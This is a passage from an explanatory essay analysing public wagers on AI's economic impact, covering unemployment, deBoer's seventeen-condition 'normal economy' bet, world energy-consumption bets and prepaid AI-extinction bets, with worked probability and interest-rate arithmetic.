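Unemployment averaged more than 8% in eight of the 78 years from 1948 to 2025, or about 10% of them. The yearly averages up to 2023 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). Unemployment can't have averaged more than 8% in 2024 or 2025, since Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October* reported that the 4.6% first published for November 2025 was the highest rate in four years.

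| Years above 8% | Average unemployment | Average two years before the first of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| 1982–83 | 9.7%, 9.6% | 7.1% |
| 2009–12 | 9.3%, 9.6%, 8.9%, 8.1% | 4.6% |
| 2020 | 8.1% | 3.9% |

This base rate of 10% overstates Manheim's chances, because high unemployment tends to last for years, and he and Grilo made their bet when the rate was only a little above 4%. The year they bet on began about 19 months later. A fairer comparison takes only the years in which unemployment averaged 4.5% or less and looks at the average two years later. That later average is known for 20 such years, and it was above 8% in only one case, from 2018 to 2020. Raising the cutoff to 5% adds the cases of 1973 to 1975 and 2007 to 2009, which makes three in 27, or 11%.

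Even 2020, the first year of the pandemic, only just qualified. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April but fell so fast that it averaged 8.1% for the year.

Judging by past experience, Manheim therefore has roughly a 5 to 11% chance of winning, well below the 33% he needs. Commenting on Grilo's post, Nick Laing thought there was a decent chance of a recession unrelated to AI, but not a one in three chance of one that bad. Manheim's side is worth taking only for someone who believes 2027 will be very unlike the years in the table.

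### Manheim's reasons and Kwa's objection

Manheim thought so because he expects powerful AI fairly soon, and because he was pessimistic about US economic policy under President Trump and saw a growing risk of recession. He argued that the success of AI companies was masking weakness in the rest of the economy. If they kept doing well, that would at least weakly imply that AI was displacing workers, and if they did badly, the stock market would crash. Either way, he thought, the wider economy could suffer a major setback unless some other part of it recovered strongly. He also said the money would be worth more to him if he was right.

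This argument leaves out the possibility that AI companies do well and create jobs in the process, which is part of what happened in the following year. The Los Angeles Times says the boom in AI investment has increased blue-collar hiring. In November 2026, factories added 13,000 jobs and construction firms 8,000, while total employment fell by 6,000. That is a small effect in a labour force of 170 million, and the jobs building data centres are temporary. But unemployment was about half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, whereas Manheim's argument implied that it would rise.

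The outlook for 2027 doesn't help him much either. Samuel Tombs of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics told the newspaper he expected job growth of only 50,000 a month in the first half of the year, partly because companies were using AI for work that people used to do. In 2024 that would have been too few jobs to keep unemployment from rising. According to The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026), economists now think the country needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month, because more people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving. If so, the job growth Tombs expects would still leave the unemployment rate roughly where it is.

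The AI researcher Thomas Kwa said he would take Grilo's side, although he takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. For unemployment to pass 8%, he argued, AI would have to remove jobs faster than people can find others, and do so during the economic upswing that such AI would create. In his view, robots would not be good enough to take over physical work by mid-2027, so high unemployment would have to come from jobs that people can do remotely on a computer. It would also require an odd kind of automation that replaces those workers without making the industry much more productive. He added that 2029 "could be a different story".

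Kwa's strongest point is about physical work. A dismissed accountant may not want to work in a warehouse or a care home, but many people in that position will eventually take such a job if those employers are hiring. They will earn less and may be miserable, but they won't count as unemployed. The argument is weaker about speed, because retraining takes time and a sudden wave of dismissals could push the unemployment rate up for a year or two even if everyone eventually found work.

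Grilo promptly offered Kwa the same bet for 2029, with $10,000 against $5,000. Kwa declined and said he had no strong view on unemployment or short timelines.

### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer proposed a much broader bet. He offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. The bet has seventeen conditions, and deBoer would lose if any one of them failed. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reproduces them on its page *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*

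| Group | Conditions that must all hold |
|---|---|
| Labour market (3) | Unemployment at most 18%; labour force participation at ages 25–54 at least 68%; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth and productivity (2) | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| Prices and markets (2) | S&P 500 share index between 60% below and 225% above its earlier level; inflation between −2% and 18% a year on average |
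| Companies (2) | Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 between 2% and 35%; five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500 |
| White-collar work (4) | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; median real pay in computing down by at most 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school |
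| Inequality (4) | Gini coefficient below 0.60; top 1% receive under 35% of income; top 0.1% own under 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

The unemployment threshold is 18%, a level the United States has not seen since the Great Depression. In a labour force of today's size, that is nearly 31 million people. The reason it is so high is given in a comment, evidently by deBoer, under a post by the economist Arnold Kling. The pandemic had pushed the rate to about 15% only a few years earlier, and he found it hard to set thresholds that a similar catastrophe, unrelated to AI, would not cross.

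He solved that problem at the price of allowing an enormous amount of disruption. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have a job. If participation in that age group fell to 68% and 18% of those still in the labour force were unemployed, the share with a job would be

0.68 × 0.82 = 56%.

Three in ten of the people in this age group who now work would have lost their jobs, but both conditions would still hold. Other conditions would probably fail in such an economy, but the labour market figures alone would not require deBoer to pay anything.

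The productivity condition is much tighter. A rise of 20% over three years is an average of 6.3% a year, and the limit for any single year is 8%. If MacAskill won his bet with Moll by early 2029 through a year of 15% growth, productivity would almost certainly have grown by more than 8% that year, and deBoer would lose as well. Real GDP growth would not decide deBoer's bet, because one year of 15% growth between two years of 2% growth raises GDP by only about 20%.

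### Why Alexander said no

Alexander responded with a counter-offer. He put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s, said the economic effects might take a few more years, and wrote, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The newsletter article *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes this reply and describes it as a conditional acceptance. TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show interview, described the bet as unsettled on 18 February, and the two seem never to have agreed on terms.

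DeBoer complained in that interview that AI enthusiasts make an extravagant claim and then retreat to a more modest one when challenged. This doesn't describe Alexander very well. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gives a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after that. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of getting AGI by 2027 and mass adoption within three years of it is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. This leaves out cases in which AGI arrives slightly later and spreads very quickly, but it also includes adoption as late as 2030, well after deBoer's deadline. If Alexander had matched the $5,000, he would have needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. Someone with his published views should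 turn that bet down unless he expects one of the conditions to fail for some other reason.

The charge is stronger against people who predict upheaval within two or three years. Amodei's forecasts had provoked deBoer, but the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei described to Axios in 2025 is mostly below deBoer's threshold, so deBoer could win even if Amodei is right about jobs.

Alexander and deBoer would have had to negotiate new thresholds for most of the list to make the "same bet for 2036", because several of the limits are totals for the whole period. With the numbers unchanged, Alexander would win in an entirely normal economy. Ordinary productivity growth of 2% a year adds up to 22% in ten years, more than the 20% that deBoer allowed over three, and real GDP would pass the 35% limit with growth of just over 3% a year.

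### The arithmetic of many conditions

DeBoer made each condition very easy to meet and then required all of them to hold. If the conditions were independent, the chance that they all hold would be the product of the separate chances:

*P*(all) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₇.

If each condition has a 95% chance of being met, multiplying the chances gives deBoer a 42% chance of winning, so he would probably lose even though each condition is nearly certain. He would need about 96% on each to have an even chance.

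In late February 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance that all seventeen conditions would hold at 61%. A companion page, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, lists a separate price for each condition, and in April these ranged from 71% to 92%. The seven lowest, between 71% and 87%, multiply to about 26%, and all seventeen multiply to 8%. Traders therefore gave the full set a much higher chance than the product of the separate prices. The prices date from different months, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

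Correlation explains at least some of it. The same event would break many of the conditions at once, since an AI that put 18% of the workforce out of a job would also wreck employment in professional services and probably household incomes too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an upheaval in which everything fails, and that without an upheaval only the two lowest-priced conditions are in any danger. Those are productivity, at 78%, and the occupational categories, at 71%. Their chances in a calm world are then 0.78/0.90 and 0.71/0.90, and the chance that all seventeen hold is

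0.90 × 0.867 × 0.789 = 62%,

which is almost exactly the joint price. In this example most of the other conditions would trade at 90%, close to where they did.

Thin trading explains the gap just as well. Only about 66 people had traded on the separate conditions. One of the safest conditions is that the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, stays below 0.60. It is about 0.49 in the United States and changes very slowly, yet the market price implied an 8% chance that it would reach 0.60 within three years. Someone who bets that it won't can earn at most 8 units of play money for every 92 staked, and has to wait until 2029 to collect. Few people bother, so the price of the condition stays too low. If all the conditions are independent, sixteen of them have a 99% chance each, and the occupation condition has a 71% chance, then the chance that they all hold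 is 60%, which also matches the joint price.

The joint price is not very reliable either. One user had posted an order for 2,000 units against deBoer at 66% and offered more, which is enough to hold the price down in a market where newcomers start with 1,000. The figures are good evidence that traders favoured deBoer, but only a rough guide to the exact odds.

In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years. That is close to Manifold's estimate, but it leaves out the occupation condition, which Kling considered rash. Including that condition at the market's probability would lower his estimate to roughly 43%, if it is independent of the rest. Kling also expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years, so he thought deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI.

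### One small occupation

Kling worried about the condition that no single occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics may lose 50% or more of its jobs. He imagined a tiny sub-category shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, and many official categories are far smaller than that. In *zeshen's shortform*, the LessWrong user zeshen sided with deBoer on sixteen conditions but not on this one.

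The danger comes from the number of categories. The bureau divides work into 23 major groups, such as legal occupations, and hundreds of detailed occupations, and it publishes employment figures for about 830 of the latter. Suppose each of these has a chance *q* of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁸³⁰.

If *q* is one in a thousand, this comes to 56%, so deBoer would be more likely than not to lose even if the other sixteen conditions were certain to hold. With only the major groups, the same *q* gives about 2%. The detailed list would imply the market's price of 71% if *q* were around one in 2,400.

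DeBoer did not specify which level he meant, and traders disagreed. One assumed that "category" meant the major groups, while another replied that the bureau's own manual uses the word for the narrow ones. The second trader pointed to interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does cheaply. American employers have about 50,000 of them on their payrolls. If half of those jobs disappeared, the country would have lost about one job in 6,500, and deBoer would owe $5,000 under the narrow reading.

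A category can also shrink without anyone losing a job if the classification changes. A trader cited health care support as a forecasting failure because the bureau had predicted 23% growth between 2014 and 2024 and employment rose by 88%. Much of that rise came from a new edition of the classification, which moved personal care aides into the group and shrank the one they had been in.

Another trader complained that either side could lose the bet even if events supported its view. DeBoer would win if growth stayed just under his limits, though such growth would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI. He would lose if one small occupation disappeared, even though that would fit his view that AI will eliminate some jobs in an otherwise mundane economy. One of deBoer's readers proposed a size limit of a million jobs, which would remove most of the risk from small categories.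 Naming a few occupations in advance would also remove that risk, as the condition on developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers already does.

### What the unemployment rate misses

The same loss of jobs can produce very different unemployment rates, because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted in the rate. Suppose AI eliminates eight million American jobs and everything else stays as it was in November 2026.

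| What the eight million do | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Participation rate, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All look for work | 14.9 million | 8.7% | 61.8% |
| Half stop looking | 10.9 million | 6.5% | 60.3% |
| All stop looking | 6.9 million | 4.2% | 58.9% |

If the losses lasted for all of 2027, Manheim would win in the top row and lose in the other two, though the same number of people would be out of work in all three.

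Something similar has been happening on a small scale. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of unemployed Americans fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026), and the unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million over the same year, according to IBTimes UK. Subtracting the unemployed from the labour force leaves about 163.7 million people with jobs at the start and 163.6 million at the end. The comparison is rough because the bureau updates its population estimates every January, but it suggests that unemployment fell without a rise in the number of people working. Economists point to retirements and tighter immigration, though the monthly figures cannot establish the reasons.

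In November 2026, 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Adding them to both the unemployed and the labour force would raise the unemployment rate to about 7%. Only 328,000 of them were "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them. Many of the others were not looking because they were ill, studying or caring for relatives.

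The unemployment rate doesn't reflect shorter hours either. The bureau counts anyone with a part-time job as employed, including the 4.5 million people who worked part-time in November because they could not get full-time hours. If all employers responded to AI by cutting hours by 10% and kept all their staff, the country would lose as much work as if they had dismissed 16 million people, but the unemployment rate would not change.

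Pay can also fall without changing the unemployment rate. A software developer who loses a well-paid job and finds another at half the salary counts as employed before and after. Kwa's scenario, in which displaced office workers find other work, would probably look like this. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, the smallest gain in almost six years, but a slow labour market could explain that without AI.

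Job losses among young workers have little effect on the national unemployment rate because young workers are a small share of the labour force. The Standard reports that young Americans "have virtually been locked out of the labor market" in an article that also gives an unemployment rate of 4%. Americans aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so if their unemployment rate rose by ten percentage points, the national rate would rise by only 0.9 points. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs could therefore come true for a whole generation of graduates without national unemployment getting close to Manheim's threshold.

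People with different fears about AI and jobs should therefore bet on different figures.

| Claim about AI | Suitable indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It will cause a sudden wave of job losses | Unemployment rate, averaged over a year | Any deep recession raises it |
| It will drive people out of work for good | Labour force participation at ages 25–54 | Also changes with child care, illness and study |
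| It will leave fewer people with jobs, whether or not they look for another | Share of people aged 25–54 who have a job | Misses shorter hours and lower pay |
| It will reduce the amount of human work | Total hours worked per adult | Falls as the population ages |
| It will make human work less valuable | Median real pay | Can rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| It will shut out beginners | Employment of graduates in their early twenties, compared with older graduates | Small samples make it erratic |
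| It will replace a particular profession | Employment in a named, large occupation | Changes in classification |

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is probably the best measure for a general bet on whether AI will take people's jobs. It falls by the same amount whether people who lose their jobs keep looking for work or give up, and the age limits exclude most students and pensioners. If the eight million people who lose their jobs in the example were all in this age group, which has about 130 million people, the share would drop by six percentage points in every row of the table. A recession would also lower the share, so bettors would still need to look up how far it fell in 2009 and 2020 before choosing a threshold.

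## What would a bet on energy consumption test?

Energy is harder to redefine than output or employment. A joule is the same in every country and needs no adjustment for inflation, and agencies already track the world's total energy use. The AI systems in Karnofsky's example, which build equipment for their own purposes and sell none of it, might never appear in GDP, but like all machines they would need energy.

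### Grilo's offer

In September 2025, after turning down the unemployment bet for 2029, Kwa listed some beliefs he might bet on instead. One was that world energy consumption had a better than 25% chance of rising by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo drafted terms the same day. He would donate $12,000 to an organisation of Kwa's choice if consumption rose by more than 25% in any single year up to 2034. Otherwise Kwa would donate $4,000 to one of Grilo's choice. The figures would come from Our World in Data, a website that republishes global statistics, and the loser would pay in July 2035.

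Kwa's break-even probability was 4,000/16,000, or 25%, the minimum he had stated. At 30%, he would expect to gain $16,000 × (0.30 − 0.25) = $800, after waiting almost ten years. Kwa thought the bet was in his favour but declined. He said he was not "the best buyer of short timelines", that financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

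He said he might take even odds on the same event before 2045, for less money. That would still suit Grilo, he thought, if Grilo expected the yearly chance to stay about the same. A 25% chance over the nine years from 2026 to 2034 works out at about 3.1% a year. Over the nineteen years to 2044, the same yearly chance adds up to

1 − 0.75^(19/9) = 46%,

which is slightly less than the 50% Kwa would need. His willingness to consider even odds therefore suggests that he expected the chance to rise over time.

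Kwa suggested Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as a better opponent, and Grilo offered him the same terms on 13 September. Lifland did not reply in the discussion, and nobody else appears to have accepted since. Grilo had told Kwa that the terms were not yet an official proposal.

### Where the 30% and the 1% come from

Kwa compared his own probability with the median among AI experts, which was 30%, and the median among superforecasters, which was less than 1%. Both figures seem to come from a pilot survey that the AI evaluation organisation METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR (2025) published the results on 20 August, two weeks before Kwa's comment. The survey covered only eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters.

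The experts answered a different question from the one in Grilo's bet. The survey asked whether, by 2045, world energy consumption would double within a single year, and also whether it would halve. Doubling is much harder to reach than the bet's 25% rise, but the survey's deadline is ten years later, so the experts' 30% doesn't apply directly to the bet.

The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so the experts' was at least 36 times as high. With only eight experts, one changed answer could move their median noticeably, and METR warns that some of its averages are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. A gap this wide is still unlikely to be due to sampling chance, though the experts may not be typical of their field.

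METR also asked both groups to assume that AI progress had become three times as fast. Each group raised its probabilities, but the gap remained. The experts mostly thought that this acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI, and they doubted that even AGI would change energy use so much, because there would be physical obstacles and people would intervene. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among economists, who expected only moderate growth even when told to assume rapid progress.

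No one seems to have asked the energy question again, so whether the gap has narrowed is unknown. Both groups have come to expect more from AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in about a year. Among superforecasters, that answer overtook "technology of the decade" as the most common. But a technology can be that important without doubling the world's energy use in a year, as electricity was.

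### How much energy is 25%?

The play-money market *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?* quotes Our World in Data's total for 2022, 178,899 terawatt-hours (TWh). With growth of 1.5% a year, the total for 2025 would be about 187,000 TWh, and a quarter of that is about 47,000 TWh. China, the largest consumer, uses roughly that much in a year. To win, Kwa would have needed global consumption to rise by about that amount in twelve months.

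The world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the required rise is nearly a hundred times that. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty because the required rise is in primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations waste. A typical fossil-fuel plant burns about 2.5 units of fuel for each unit of electricity, and Our World in Data has traditionally scaled up wind and solar output to make it comparable with fossil-fuel power. On that basis, data centres used about 1,200 TWh of primary energy, or 0.65% of the world total, and the required rise is about 39 times that.

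| Quantity | Primary energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-gigawatt AI training run, kept going for a year | 350 TWh |
| All data centres in 2025 | 1,200 TWh |
| Largest yearly rise on record (2021) | About 8,600 TWh |
| Rise needed for Kwa's side to win | About 47,000 TWh |

The training run is at the top of the 4 to 16 gigawatt range that Epoch AI projects for the largest runs in 2030. Energy consumption rose by a record amount in 2021, but that rise was just under 6%, and most of it was recovery from the pandemic. The fastest percentage growth since yearly figures begin in 1965 was between 6 and 7%, at the end of the 1960s. In the mainstream projections in Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, demand grows only slowly until 2050.

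If the whole increase were electricity, the world would need another 18,800 TWh of it, about 60% more than it generates now. That takes an average output of

18,800 TWh / 8,760 hours = 2,150 gigawatts.

Nuclear power would require about 2,400 large new reactors, and the world has a little over 400. Solar panels produce about 15% of their rated capacity over a year, so the same output would take about 14,000 gigawatts of them, roughly 25 times what the world installed in 2025. Those figures assume that all the reactors or panels run from the first of January. If they came online at a steady rate through the year, they would run for only six months on average, and the world would have to build twice as much capacity.

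The superforecasters pointed to the low base rate and thought a doubling would require breakthroughs in both producing and distributing energy. A few thought fusion was the only plausible way to achieve it.

The opposing argument is that machines could build the machines. A solar panel on Earth takes one to two years to generate the energy that went into making it. The formula for growth through AI workers, *i*/*n*, works here too, with *i* as the share of the world's energy that goes into making panels and *n* as the payback time. For growth of 25% a year and a payback time of eighteen months, *i* has to be

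0.25 × 1.5 = 37.5%.

At present it is about 1.5%. People could hardly reorganise industry on that scale in a few years, but robots that built more robots and panels might. A panel in space would also receive about eight times as much sunlight, which would shorten the payback time. No known physical law rules this out, and the argument is a serious reply to the superforecasters over a long enough period. It is weaker for Grilo's deadline of 2034, because capable robots would have to exist, multiply and take over much of heavy industry within nine years.

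### What the total can miss

Economic output can grow a great deal without much more energy. The US economy grew by about 45% between 2005 and 2024 while its energy use fell slightly. AI that did office work could repeat this on a larger scale. Suppose it replaced 500 million office workers, and each replacement drew one kilowatt around the clock, about as much as one top-end AI chip. Together they would use 4,380 TWh of electricity a year, or about 11,000 TWh of primary energy, which is 6% of the world total. Grilo would therefore win the bet even if all these workers were replaced in one year, despite the drastic change in the labour market.

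Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have outcomes like this in mind. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), the median of 28 forecasts was 422,000 TWh. If consumption were 200,000 TWh when AGI arrived, it would have to grow by an average of 16% a year to reach that level. That is extraordinary growth but below Grilo's threshold, though a single year could still exceed it. An earlier Metaculus forecast by 19 people gave a one in four chance that consumption would be less than about 232,000 TWh, which requires growth of only 3% a year from the same starting point. Someone could therefore be sure that AGI will arrive by 2029 and still reasonably take Grilo's side.

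The bet mostly tests whether AI will set off a huge expansion of physical industry before 2035. A sceptic's win would count against that forecast, but it would provide little evidence about whether AI had transformed research, office work or the professions.

The condition could also be met for the wrong reason, because Grilo's draft compares each year only with the one before, so a recovery from a collapse could count. If consumption fell from 100 to 79 and then returned to 100, the recovery would be a 27% rise. This would take a far worse disaster than the pandemic, as consumption fell by only about 4% in 2020. The peak rule in MacAskill and Moll's bet would prevent this, and Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* has a similar rule. In December 2024, its 39 forecasters gave a median of 2082, with the middle half of their distribution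 running from 2040 to 2196.

Measured energy consumption depends on the accounting method. When a solar farm replaces a coal plant and people use as much electricity as before, 40 units of solar power can replace 100 units of coal. The world total then falls by 60 if statisticians count the solar power directly, but stays the same if they use the substitution method, which counts solar power as the fuel it replaces.

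The Energy Institute, which compiles much of the data that Our World in Data uses, put world consumption at about 620 exajoules for 2023 by the substitution method. A year later it switched its headline figure to the other approach and reported 592 exajoules for 2024, although the world had used more energy. Such a switch is unlikely to produce a false 25% jump, because statisticians normally recalculate earlier years. But it changes how much solar power people would have to build to reach a 25% rise. A 25% rise on 592 exajoules is about 41,000 TWh. If each unit of solar power counts only once, panels would have to generate all of that, more than twice the 18,800 TWh needed under the substitution method. Grilo's draft specifies the website but not the method, so a final version should include both.

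### Bets that could settle sooner

A bet on the same series with a lower threshold would be more likely to detect something before 2035. An 8% rise in world consumption above its previous peak in one year would be the fastest growth on record, but it would take less than a third of the energy that Grilo's threshold requires. That rise would be about 15,000 TWh of primary energy, still far more than data centres alone could cause.

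Electricity demand responds faster than total energy demand. In *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected it to grow more than twice as fast. Some of that growth comes from air conditioning, industry and electric cars rather than AI. National figures would show the effect of data centres more clearly than a world total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts US growth of close to 2% in 2026, and no year since 1990 has reached 5%. A bet that US electricity consumption will grow by 5% in some year before 2031 would test whether the data centre building boom is as large as its promoters expect. Fortune (2025) reports that the IEA expected investment in data centres to reach $580 billion in 2025, more than investment in oil supply.

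Texas would make an even more sensitive test. Forecasters there expect annual electricity demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Demand would have to grow by at least 7.2% a year on average. Anyone who suspects that developers are announcing far more data centres than they will build could bet on half that rate, and the grid operator's metered demand would determine who won.

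A bet on the electricity that data centres use would have to rely on estimates, because nobody measures all of it. The figure of 485 TWh for 2025 is one estimate. The World Economic Forum cites another, from the International Data Center Authority, of 67.7 gigawatts, which comes to 593 TWh over a year and is 22% higher. Forecasts differ even more. Brookings quotes an IEA base case of 945 TWh for 2030, which would need growth of about 14% a year from 485 TWh, but also an earlier estimate that use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. Energy Intelligence gives a range for 2030 of roughly 200 to more than 1,000 TWh. The bottom of that range is less than half of what data centres already use, so some of the projections presumably cover only part of the industry. The bettors would have to name a particular publication and agree on whether they meant AI or all computing.

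LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI, including 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. The experts expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, Wladawsky-Berger reports. According to the International Data Center Authority, all US data centres, for AI and other work, already used 6% in 2025.

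It may also be hard to find people to take both sides of a near-term bet. Someone who is sure world energy use won't jump by 25% in a year can still expect data centres to grow quickly, and would then have no reason to bet against that growth. A more promising opponent would be someone who thinks investment in AI is a bubble and many planned data centres will never open.

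## Can anyone bet on a catastrophe?

If Ruth bets Carl that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2031 and she is right, Carl will be dead and unable to pay her. If she is wrong, she has to pay him. A pessimist can only lose money on an ordinary bet on human extinction, so Ruth should refuse it at any odds, even if she is 99% sure of disaster. Carl could therefore learn nothing about her beliefs from her refusal.

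### The doubter pays first

A prepaid bet avoids this problem. The doubter pays the believer at the start, and the believer returns the money with a premium if the catastrophe has not happened by an agreed date. If the catastrophe does happen, the believer has at least had the use of the money before it.

Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Caplan (2017) reproduces the terms, which Yudkowsky drafted. Caplan paid $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world.

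The money doubles in 13 years, so the yearly interest rate *i* satisfies (1 + *i*)¹³ = 2, and

*i* = 2^(1/13) − 1 = 5.5%.

This is a real rate, because Yudkowsky's payment rises with inflation.

Grilo made a larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he wanted more money for animal welfare charities, so he looked for someone very worried about AI. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The bet lasts 3.67 years, so the interest rate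 is 2^(1/3.67) − 1, or 20.8% a year.

Colbourn has since accepted similar deals. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom* (2025), a forum user called bruce describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for two later payments. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying Colbourn $250.

| Doubter and believer | Paid at the start | Repayment if people survive, before inflation | Real interest per year |
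|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 20.8% |
| bruce–Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026, $4,375 in January 2028 | About 21% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 by 2030 | At least 19% |

Yudkowsky and Colbourn both agreed to pay back double, and most of the jump from 5.5% to about 20% comes from the shorter period, so it doesn't show that believers had become much more worried.

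### When is it better than a loan?

Suppose the doubter pays an amount *X* now and receives *kX* after *T* years if the world survives. Let *q* be the chance of extinction before then, and *r* the yearly return the doubter wants on money that is certain to come back. His expected receipt is (1 − *q*)*kX*, while *X* growing at his required return would become *X*(1 + *r*)^*T*. He gains if

(1 − *q*)*k* > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

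For Grilo's bet, *k* is 2. He uses a return of 5% a year, the long-run average for shares worldwide, which gives 1.05^3.67 = 1.20, so he needs at least a 1.20/2 = 60% chance of getting the money. At the same 5% return, Caplan needed a 94% chance for his 2017 bet, because it ran for 13 years and 1.05^13 = 1.89.

The formula assumes that extinction would not destroy the value of the doubter's alternative, which makes sense if he would otherwise spend or donate the money now. If he would have kept it in shares until the same date, extinction would make those worthless too. The factor 1 − *q* then cancels from both sides of the inequality, so he gains whenever *k* is above (1 + *r*)^*T*. Caplan was close to this view when he called his deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Grilo keeps his savings in a share fund, so his 60% is really the chance he needs of Colbourn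 paying if the world survives.

The believer's side is stranger. She repays only if the world survives, which sounds like a valuable concession. The economist Scott Sumner saw the catch in a comment on Caplan's post: "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" If she borrowed from a bank at a yearly rate *b*, she would also repay only if there were still a bank and a borrower. Her expected repayments per dollar are (1 − *q*)*k* under the bet and (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*)^*T* under the loan, so the bet is cheaper only if

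*k* < (1 + *b*)^*T*.

Her estimate of *q* has disappeared from the comparison.

Suppose Carl gives Ruth $1,000 and she promises to pay him $1,500 in five years if people are still alive, with no inflation. Carl puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and wants a return of 4% a year. He can expect 0.99 × $1,500 = $1,485, well above the $1,217 he requires. Ruth puts the risk at 30%. If a bank would lend to her at 7% a year, she would owe it $1,403, which is $97 less than she would owe Carl, so she should borrow from the bank. If the bank charged 10%, she would owe it $1,611 and Carl's offer would be better. At either rate, her best choice would be the same if she put the risk at 90% or at zero.

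Ruth's estimate does affect whether she wants to borrow. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, she expects to repay 0.7 × $1,500 = $1,050 for the $1,000 she gets today. If she puts it above one in three, she expects to repay less than she borrowed. But people with no fear of AI also take out loans on worse terms, for example to buy a car they need.

A prepaid bet therefore reveals very little about the believer's *q*. It can put a ceiling on the doubter's *q* if he would otherwise have used the money straight away. In Grilo's case that ceiling is 40%, far above the risk he believes in, and someone who thought there was a one in three chance of extinction could also have accepted the bet. A doubter who agreed to *k* = 1.21 would reveal much more, because he could tolerate a risk of only about 1%. He would also have to be almost certain that the believer would pay.

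Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the same logic to a whole economy, arguing that if people in general expected AI soon, real interest rates would be high.

Yudkowsky said that his bet did not necessarily express a strong view about the date. He had lost two wagers of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on the Go program AlphaGo and the other on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He said he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to keep the world going until 2030.

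### Why Colbourn accepted 20.8%

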